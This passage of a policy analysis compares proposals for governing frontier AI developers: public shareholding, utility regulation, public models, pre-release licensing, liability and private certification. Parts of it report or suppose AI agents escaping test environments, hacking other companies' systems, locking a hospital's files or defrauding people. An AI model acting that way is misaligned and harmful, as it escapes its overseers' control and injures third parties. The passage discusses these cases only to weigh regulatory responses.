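Money explains much of the rest. The board that oversees the two universities granted their national AI institute 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, plus computing time. Petersen notes in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, gave research projects 8.5 million chip-hours in one round of awards. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that time would be worth about $21 million. OpenEuroLLM has more than 10 million chip-hours, worth about $25 million at the same price. Tan and colleagues admit that its models are still unremarkable beside the leading open ones.

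### Could a public model keep up?

A government that wanted to compete with ChatGPT would have to spend much more. Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and they estimate that running ChatGPT for its more than 900 million users costs perhaps $5 billion a year, or about $5.50 per user. On those figures, a service for 270 million American adults would cost about $1.5 billion a year to run, plus $1 billion for a new model each year.

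The true cost would probably be several times higher than $2.5 billion. The estimate leaves out researchers' pay and failed experiments, and someone who has AI agents working all day uses far more computing than someone who asks a few questions. But the United States could still afford it if Congress wanted to, since even $10 billion a year would be less than 2% of what investors planned to spend on AI in 2026.

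Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public model would add much, because private investors already spend so heavily. Their own evidence both supports and weakens this view. If a developer can catch up with last year's best model for a few million dollars, a government can too, but private companies will already be offering something similar. If catching up becomes expensive, a public model will be more valuable because the public will have fewer private alternatives, but it will also cost far more.

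Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope to answer the charge that governments are inefficient. These projects show that public bodies can build difficult technology, but none had to keep up with private competitors that release a better product every few months. A closer example is LAION, a non-profit that trained image and sound models on public supercomputers. Tan and colleagues say people were downloading its main sound model 14 million times a month in January 2026. Public computing can therefore produce leading tools in narrower fields, and a government might get more for its money by funding such tools than by imitating ChatGPT.

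A public option is also useful when the market works well. A company can withdraw a free model or change its terms, whereas a public body can promise to maintain a model for hospitals and schools for a decade. A later government could break that promise, but everyone could keep using any version the public body had already released.

### How they compare with ownership

On the five tests, utility regulation and a public option have almost opposite strengths from the Sanders bill:

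| | Utility regulation | Public option | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a dangerous release | None, unless the law adds it | Only over its own models | Some, if the question reaches the board |
| Who gains financially | Customers, if prices fall | Users, at taxpayers' expense | Everyone, if the fund has cash and Congress pays it out |
| New and foreign developers | Covers companies that sell in the country | Competes with all of them, controls none | Covers new American companies, but not Chinese ones |
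| Main danger of abuse | Companies capture the commission | Government controls one chatbot | Government influences every large AI company |
| Prospects | Lawful if owners earn a fair return, but needs new laws | No takings dispute, but needs annual funding | Probably fails in court as written |

Utility regulation is legally safer because it protects investors. The Supreme Court has accepted price controls on essential businesses since an 1877 case about grain elevators, but it requires regulators to let owners earn a fair return. Billionaire owners would therefore keep their shares and a reasonable profit. Someone who lost a call-centre job to AI would get cheaper AI but no new income, so utility regulation does little for voters who worry most about inequality.

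Like public ownership, utility regulation would not cover foreign models that people download and run themselves. In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, Bryson (2026) argues that countries need treaties to regulate utilities that operate across borders. She wants groups of willing countries to sign them without waiting for the whole world to agree.

A public option leaves private companies free to release whatever they like, so it offers the least protection of the three against dangerous models. But it limits the damage a bad government can do. If a president made the public chatbot flatter him, people could switch to Claude or Gemini, whereas the Sanders fund would give the government influence over the companies behind both. Running a public model could also improve regulation. Vincent and colleagues argue that officials learn things by building AI that they can't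 learn from overseeing it. A commission with its own data centre would more easily tell whether an operator needed $12 billion of chips.

Public opinion may favour some form of regulation. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, cite an October poll in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules for AI, though this doesn't show that they would support a utility commission. Schneier and Sanders want Democrats to curb the power of the big technology companies and build "AI that works for everyone". Congress would have to create any national commission, but a state can start a public option by itself, as New York did with Empire AI.

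## How does ownership compare with licensing and approval before release?

Licensing exists to keep dangerous models off the market. A public chatbot can't block a private model, and a utility commission can do so only if the law gives it extra powers. Governments already have to approve new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, and private investors still own most of the companies that make them.

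### How a licence would work

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The first legal question is whether the model needs a licence. Many proposals since 2023 base this on the amount of computation used in training. Engineers estimate that amount by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. This model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the threshold is 10^26, the developer has to apply for a licence.

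The developer must then show that the model is acceptably safe. Here that would mean testing whether the model can break into a network such as a power company's, whether users can get round the safeguards against such attacks, and whether thieves could copy the model from the developer's computers.

Someone other than the developer has to check the results. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI has no independent market of private assessors yet, so the government may have to do the checking itself at first, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could also be faster and more independent,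 since there are only about five frontier developers. But it warns that a mandatory test is only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry it out.

The agency wouldn't have to be enormous. If five developers each released six models a year, and 30 evaluators spent six weeks on each model, the work would take 5,400 person-weeks, or about 115 full-time staff. Hiring them would be the hard part, because the developers want to hire the same people.

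Officials could approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as allowing only vetted security teams to use it for the first six months. After a refusal, the developer could improve the safeguards and apply again, or go to court. The law also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If the developer may release the model when officials are late, an understaffed agency will let through models it hasn't finished reviewing, but if the developer must wait, the agency can keep a product off the market by never deciding.

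After release, the developer would have to report serious incidents, apply again after major changes, and withdraw the model if the regulator suspended the licence. Withdrawal works only while the model runs on the developer's own computers. Officials would need to be much surer that a model was safe before approving it for download, because nobody can recall copies that thousands of people already have.

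### From a 2023 idea to three bills

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues published the best-known version of the idea, *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to regulators, and enforcement that could include licences. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper.

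Licensing then lost favor. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers only to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should instead publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces the latest change of mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. By September, the left-leaning groups Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action had joined the conservative Institute for Family Studies in a letter to the Senate. The letter called for the government to set binding safety standards and for independent evaluators to examine models before companies use them, even internally (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

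Three bills were on the table in early December. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in who does the testing and what a developer needs before release:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
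|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Models must meet government standards |
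| Status | July version in committee, summary of revision published in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system, in which a model stays off the market until the government approves it. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that Congress should require independent monitors inside every AI company and not rely on volunteers.

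The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. Besides testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research. The bill would also make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. Its weak point is that most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

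The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The original version would have stopped states from passing certain new laws on frontier AI. The revision instead sets a federal minimum and also addresses the danger of AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

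Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a quick hearing, followed by review in the federal courts (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Congress would receive a copy of every order. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 was about $129 million a day, so a company that size could afford the penalty for a single violation and carry on. Its executives would probably worry more about being prosecuted for wilful violations.

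That version would also have restrained the government by giving federal officials only one procedure for restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Trump administration had no such procedure to follow when it forced Anthropic's Fable model offline in June. Under that version, a president could still have tried to act on other grounds, such as export controls.

Congress may take none of these bills as its starting point. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on their own draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models but override state AI laws. Every bill from this Congress expires on 3 January. Democrats then take control of Congress, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. Some Republicans are closer to the Democrats on this issue than one might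 expect. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that received the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

### Rules that already exist

Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that sets up federal reviews of new frontier models before release. The reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call, but refusing one would be risky after what happened to Fable. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and his colleagues therefore describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the administration already does. The United States has something like a licence for frontier AI, but no statute sets the standard,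 the deadline or the right to appeal.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. All these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open models. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later order it off the market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

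California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires transparency. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. An earlier version of the act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiators removed that clause.

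IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Illinois legislators passed a comparable bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal proposals came out. California is now considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies, so states may adopt such rules before Congress does.

### Models that never leave the company

A licence that applies only at release may come too late. A developer can use a new model for months to write code, run experiments and train its successor before any customer sees it. During that time the model could escape or somebody could steal it. Rep. Sara Jacobs complained in the announcement of the SAFE AI Act that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

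Licensing could make this problem worse. If release requires a four-month approval process and internal use requires no approval, a developer whose model speeds up its own research has a good reason to keep it in-house. That reason is getting stronger. In November, Hashim and his colleagues reported evidence that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

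The SAFE AI Act deals with internal use most directly, because government evaluators would test models before developers use them internally, as well as before release. Hashim thinks CAISI's power over human oversight would, in effect, allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The July FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also covered internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop other AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. California already requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

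"Internal use" is hard to define, since engineers run a model constantly while training it. A workable law might require the test before the model first gets access to the internet or to the company's own code. Officials would also need to be on site, because a company can hide an experiment more easily than a product launch.

Public shareholding has an advantage here, at least in principle, because the Sanders fund's directors could ask about any model, released or not. But directors typically meet several times a year and depend on what executives tell them, whereas an evaluator working in the laboratory could see the model running.

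### What a computing threshold misses

The amount of computing used to train a model is a popular threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to what the model can do, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold.

If better data let the developer train the hacking model on 30 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the computing used would fall from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25. The model would be just as dangerous but would no longer need a licence. Any fixed threshold will become outdated as better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability.

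Congress could lower the threshold to 10^25, the EU's figure and the starting figure in the Sanders bill. That would cover more of these models, but also more developers whose models pose little danger. Testing what each model can do would be more accurate, but officials would have to test a model before they knew whether the law required testing.

A better solution is to cover companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with a developer's spending on AI research as the main trigger. The July FRONTIER Act took a similar approach. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the act tied coverage to "substantial AI research and development". Once the law covers a company, it can require testing of every model the company builds, however cheap the training run was.

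Sales are a worse trigger because a serious developer could have little or no revenue. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A start-up like Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars without selling a product, could stay below that line. The Sanders bill has the same gap, since its tax begins at $200 million in annual sales. A company that built a very powerful model and used it only for its own research might owe the public no shares.

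### Does licensing protect the biggest companies?

Since Altman's 2023 testimony, critics have accused large developers of wanting licences to keep out competitors. The cost of licensing would indeed burden smaller companies more. A $50 million application would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. Delay also hurts a start-up more, because it may run out of money while it waits.

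Franklin replies that the FRONTIER Act covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone. This is a good answer for most start-ups, which build products on other companies' models. It is a weaker answer for one trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Licensing is a bigger problem for open models. If a licence requires the developer to be able to withdraw the model, no downloadable model can qualify, and buyers would lose some of the cheapest alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic.

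The companies' lobbying doesn't fit very well with the accusation that they want regulation to shut out newcomers. A company that wanted a high barrier would ask for a strict law. But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill Anthropic circulated was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry also objected to the audits in the June draft as too aggressive. The industry looks more interested in lenient rules than in high barriers, though lenient rules are a form of regulatory capture too.

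How much a licence protects incumbents also depends on what officials may consider. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major airline for 40 years, could reject an applicant because the public didn't need another airline. Aviation safety officials assess whether the aircraft and its operator are safe, and many new airlines have passed that test since 1978. Officials who license AI should likewise judge safety. Public money could pay for small developers' tests, and officials could reuse results when a new model differed little from an approved one.

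### Licences, shares or both?

Licensing is much better than the Sanders bill at stopping a dangerous release. It keeps a model off the market until a regulator approves it, whereas the Sanders bill would usually let executives release a model without asking the public's directors. Licensing also covers start-ups and Chinese companies that sell in the United States, even if they have given the public no shares. Like ownership, it has trouble controlling foreign models that people download, although Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed ones.

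Ownership is much better at sharing the money from AI. A licensing office could charge fees, as the US drug regulator does, but they would cover little more than the office itself. At $5 million a model, 30 applications a year would bring in $150 million, less than 50 cents for each American. That would easily pay for 115 evaluators, but it would not help a person who lost a job to AI.

A government could abuse either ownership or licensing. A president could have officials refuse a licence to a developer whose chatbot criticised the government, or hint at a refusal during a contract dispute. But a company can challenge a formal refusal in court more easily than quiet pressure from a government-appointed director. Much of the protection against abuse would come from details such as published standards and fixed deadlines, which the current voluntary system lacks.

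Licensing is also more likely than public ownership to survive a legal challenge, because it doesn't take shares from a company's owners. Companies could still argue that it restricts free speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government couldn't require a licence to publish encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. A licensing rule for AI would be most vulnerable to this argument when applied to open models, because publishing a downloadable model is more like publishing code than running a paid chatbot is.

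Congress could combine public ownership with licensing and approval before release. Sanders proposed both kinds of control in 2026. Three months after his ownership bill, he unveiled one that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An earlier bipartisan bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require a federal plan with recommendations on certification and licensing, according to the text on Congress.wiki, and its sponsors listed "potential nationalization" among the options for dealing with superintelligence.

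If Congress combined public ownership with licensing, the licensing office would have to be independent of the fund, whose shares would lose value whenever the office refused a model. The fund would also have less need for votes, because the office would decide which models were safe enough to release. It could collect the same money from non-voting shares, but the public would lose influence over decisions that have nothing to do with catastrophe. A safety licence wouldn't stop a developer from selling a safe model that replaced every call-centre worker in the country, unless Congress told officials to consider jobs as well.

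## How does ownership compare with liability, competition law and private certification?

A licensing office decides whether a model may go on sale. Liability, competition law and private certification leave that decision to the developer but are meant to give it better reasons to decide well. They appeal to people who distrust AI companies but don't want the government to own them or approve every product.

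### Liability

Suppose a developer can spend $30 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the safeguard saves an expected $100 million. A developer that has to pay for the damage will buy the safeguard, even if no official knows it exists. Lawfare notes that the threat of a costly settlement can also make companies more careful, so few cases have to reach a verdict.

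The incentive weakens if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, or if victims can't prove who caused it. Here the developer has assets of $50 billion:

| | Damage | What the developer would expect to pay | Safeguard's value to the public | Safeguard's value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays in full | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Damage exceeds its assets | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $10 billion | $500 million |
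| Victims can prove the cause one time in ten | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |

The developer would refuse to spend $1 billion on the safeguard when the damage exceeds its assets, even though the public would gain ten times that. It would refuse to spend even the $30 million when the cause is hard to prove. Very large companies have the same problem. Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value would shrink once investors heard about the accident, so victims could never collect most of it.

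Proving liability is already difficult, because a hospital can't sue a developer if it never learns whose model broke into its network. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software library. The company has not said whether it told European regulators about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report may partly explain this.

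The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better when companies know more about a risk than officials do, while regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would escape being sued. Both conditions apply to frontier AI.

If AI developers had to carry $100 billion of liability insurance, victims could collect more than a small developer owns, and insurers would charge less to companies with good safeguards. But insurers normally base prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. In November 2025, several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) recalls that uncertainty about lawsuits in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford insurance.

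The US insurance scheme for nuclear power offers a compromise. Each nuclear site must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and reactor owners share the cost of a bigger accident, up to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides who pays. Under a similar scheme for AI, the public would be exposed to the worst losses without owning any shares in AI companies.

### What victims would have to prove

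Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This is hard to prove when nobody agrees on what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model state law that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the institute's summary, a developer that let people download its model would remain responsible for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even if somebody else had modified the model.

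Strict liability can stop a product that does more good than harm, because developers would pay for all the harm but don't collect all the benefits. The Institute for Law & AI argues that it shouldn't, since it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But suppose a model is worth $50 billion to its customers, earns its developer $5 billion and causes $10 billion of expected harm. Society is much better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw it or raise its price sharply.

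After the fight over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, state legislators moved away from liability and toward transparency rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). AI agents that attack other people's computers have since revived the idea of liability in Congress. The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but experts doubt that current US law covers such agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Hacking laws usually require intent, and if an agent breaks into a network without instructions, there may be no person who intended it.

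As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and locks a hospital's files. If courts read the rule as strict liability, the hospital would have to prove that the model locked the files, but not that the developer's tests were careless. The developer's liability would be less clear if a criminal had ordered the model to attack the hospital, because the user would have intended the attack.

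Other bills have similar aims. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy introduced one that would make developers and operators criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking by their AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Much of Hawley's party disagrees with his call for new AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

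Even Ball, who opposes using liability to govern frontier AI, accepts it when a developer's own model escapes and starts defrauding people. He objects to making developers pay for their customers' crimes. Nobody can sue a phone company because a swindler used a phone, and he thinks AI will be just as basic to everything people do. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone company doesn't listen to calls, whereas an AI developer can monitor requests and train its model to refuse the dangerous ones. Ball's objection is stronger for models that people download and run themselves.

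Ball also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, and that lawyers would sue whoever was richest. He gives the example of Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would be the easiest company for an American victim to sue, whether or not it was most to blame.

Most cases also settle, which leaves no precedent. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how safe a chatbot has to be.

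### Competition law

Competition authorities' powers over mergers, break-ups and rivals' access to a dominant company's services have had little effect on AI so far.

Regulators have struggled to apply merger control to AI because companies can get most of what they want without a full takeover. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive. In December, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license technology from the chip start-up Groq, and hired its leaders. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. In January 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission study warned that such partnerships could tie developers to one cloud company, but it imposed no remedy.

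Break-ups are even rarer. After a court found that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and, at first, its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. The department dropped the request about AI stakes in March 2025. In September the judge refused to order the Chrome sale, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

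He ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and barred exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's decision to exclude rival chatbots from WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy. Requiring AI companies to give rivals access may work better than breaking the companies up, because each half of a divided OpenAI would still need billions of dollars of computing to train its next model.

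The AI Now Institute, which opposes concentrated corporate power, argued in 2025 that whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society matters more than whether ChatGPT is useful. It was encouraged by the US government's antitrust cases against Google and Meta, but Meta won its case that November.

Progressives who fear monopoly have a good reason to prefer many companies to one public owner. If ten independent companies ran the leading chatbots, a president who wanted them to stop criticising the government would have to pressure ten boards. Under the Sanders proposal, the public fund would already have directors on every board. But ten competing companies like OpenAI would not satisfy AI Now, which rejects the industry's current course on large-scale AI altogether.

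Some safety advocates fear that more rivals would mean a faster race. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can spend an extra month on testing and lose very little, but it could lose the lead by doing so if five rivals were each three weeks behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a mathematical model of such a race and found that extra teams can increase the danger of a disaster. They assumed that the first team to succeed would gain enormous power, so the result applies less to companies that release similar products every few months. Two evenly matched companies might also race as hard as five.

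Competition law can also discourage caution. If the five largest developers agreed to delay a dangerous kind of model, a customer could accuse them of illegal collusion. Ball says companies hesitate even to share safety information directly for this reason. Congress could exempt genuine safety agreements, but officials would have to make sure the companies weren't using them to keep prices high.

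### Private certification

Ball wants private organisations to set the safety standards. A government commission would license several of them, and a developer could choose one to audit it every year. A developer that met the standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of its models.

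If a fraudster used a certified model to steal $100 million, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer, unless they could show that the developer had been at least grossly negligent. In return, the public would get annual audits and higher standards than the law now requires. This exchange is reasonable if the audits prevent more harm than the lost lawsuits would have. Ball suggests that Congress could limit the protection, for example to incidents with less than $500 million of damage, so that victims could still sue developers over catastrophes.

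Competing certifiers may attract clients by being lenient. Sellers of mortgage bonds paid credit rating agencies to rate the bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that collapsed before and during the 2008 crisis. The temptation could be stronger in AI, because a certifier with all five frontier developers as clients would lose perhaps a fifth of its income if one left.

Ball's answer is to punish all of a lax certifier's clients together. If the certifier missed a serious danger at one developer, the commission could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose its protection. Careful developers would therefore avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. But the punishment may be too severe to use. If one certifier covered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and the commission might well look for an excuse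 not to.

Certifiers also need a reliable way to measure what they certify. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that OpenAI's plan for federal AI rules depends on third-party audits whose methods don't exist yet.

Bills in Congress have adopted private certification more readily than the protection from lawsuits. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would oversee private verification organisations, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) noted that the draft preserved people's existing rights to sue under state common law. The July version kept licensed verifiers, who would assess the largest developers' safety plans and governance. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman praised the July version for creating a competitive market of verifiers. He runs Fathom,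 a group that promotes this approach and where Ball was a fellow.

Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the pay didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next year. Having a public body assign evaluators and collect the fees would remove most of this problem.

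Some bills would require much less of developers in exchange for protection from liability. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, would shield a developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The federal RISE Act, proposed in 2025, would offer similar protection to developers that publish technical information, which VentureBeat reported they would have to update within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. Publishing a report is easier than passing an independent audit, so the public would give up its lawsuits and get little in return.

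### The case for existing law

People who want light rules can point out that fraud, hacking, discrimination and selling dangerous products are already illegal, with or without AI. Courts can adapt these laws to harms that have happened, while legislators have to guess at future ones, and their guesses go out of date quickly. Ball notes that many of the early regulatory thresholds would have missed the first models trained to reason at length.

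A general AI regulator would also give every profession that AI threatens a single place to lobby. Lawyers and doctors could ask it to require a licensed human to review each piece of AI work, which would protect their incomes as well as the public. The people harmed by such a rule would be hard to identify, since a patient who never received an early diagnosis wouldn't know that a regulation had prevented it. Governments also find it much easier to add rules than to remove them.

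In a draft statute, Ball proposes uniform national rules for AI developers, while states would keep their general laws on contracts, consumer protection and civil rights. A bank that used a discriminatory AI model would still break the law, but a start-up wouldn't have to follow 50 sets of state rules to train a model.

The argument that new rules are unnecessary because victims can sue is quite persuasive for biased hiring software or bad financial advice. Courts can compensate the victims, and legislators can write a specific rule if the same harm keeps happening. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because compensation comes too late. It also depends on victims being able to sue, so anyone who makes it should oppose SB 3444 as well.

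### How they compare with ownership

| | Liability | Competition law | Ball's certification | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a dangerous release | Almost none before harm occurs | None | None, but an uncertified developer risks lawsuits | Some, if the question reaches the board |
| Who gains financially | Victims and their lawyers | Customers, if prices fall | Certifiers, and developers that avoid damages | Everyone, if the fund has cash and Congress pays it out |
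| New and foreign developers | Covers them, but collecting money abroad is hard | Covers companies that do business in the country | Covers only those that volunteer | Covers new American companies, but not Chinese ones |
| Main danger of abuse | Lawyers pursue the richest company | A president trades merger approval for favours | Certifiers compete to be lenient | Government influences every large AI company |
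| Prospects | Sponsors in both parties, but new rules need Congress | Main laws already exist | Several bills use private verifiers | Probably fails in court as written |

Liability and competition cases move slowly through the courts. The Exxon Valdez oil tanker ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court settled the punitive damages only in 2008. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020 and got its remedy almost five years later, after ChatGPT had changed the market. Certifiers could start much sooner, though an annual audit would miss models that a developer trained and replaced between visits. Public directors could ask questions at the next board meeting, but only after the Sanders fund had survived years of legal challenges.

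One advantage of liability is that developers can act on what they know without first explaining it to anyone. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, as the copyright case did with Anthropic's 2021 memo on paying for data, but by then the harm has usually happened. Certifiers would see test results earlier and could compare several developers. Public directors might learn more about a company's plans than plaintiffs or certifiers, but they would have to keep commercial secrets, and the fund would lose money if bad news got out.

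Ownership is the only one of these options that could pay everybody. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of what tort cases pay out, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. A call-centre worker who lost a job to AI would normally have no claim, since replacing staff with a better machine isn't a legal wrong. Competition would help that worker only as a customer, through lower AI prices, which would also leave a public fund with less profit to share.

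Congress could combine public ownership with liability, but the public would then pay part of the damages. If a public fund owned half of OpenAI and a court ordered the company to pay a hospital chain $10 billion, the fund would bear about half the cost through its shares. Legislators who had promised voters an annual payment might be tempted to cap damages, as Congress did for nuclear operators.

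## Would public ownership make AI safer?

Some people on the left want public ownership mainly because they think competition makes AI dangerous. They argue that developers that fear losing customers will cut corners on safety, whereas a single public owner could slow them all down together. Sen. Bernie Sanders made a similar argument for his own bill, saying in a press release from his office, "The American people must have the ability to slow it down."

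### How a common owner could slow a race

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have each finished a new model, and three more months of testing would make an accident less likely. If both wait, each loses $2 billion in sales. If only one waits, it loses $20 billion because customers leave, and the other gains $15 billion:

| | Anthropic waits | Anthropic releases |
|---|---|---|
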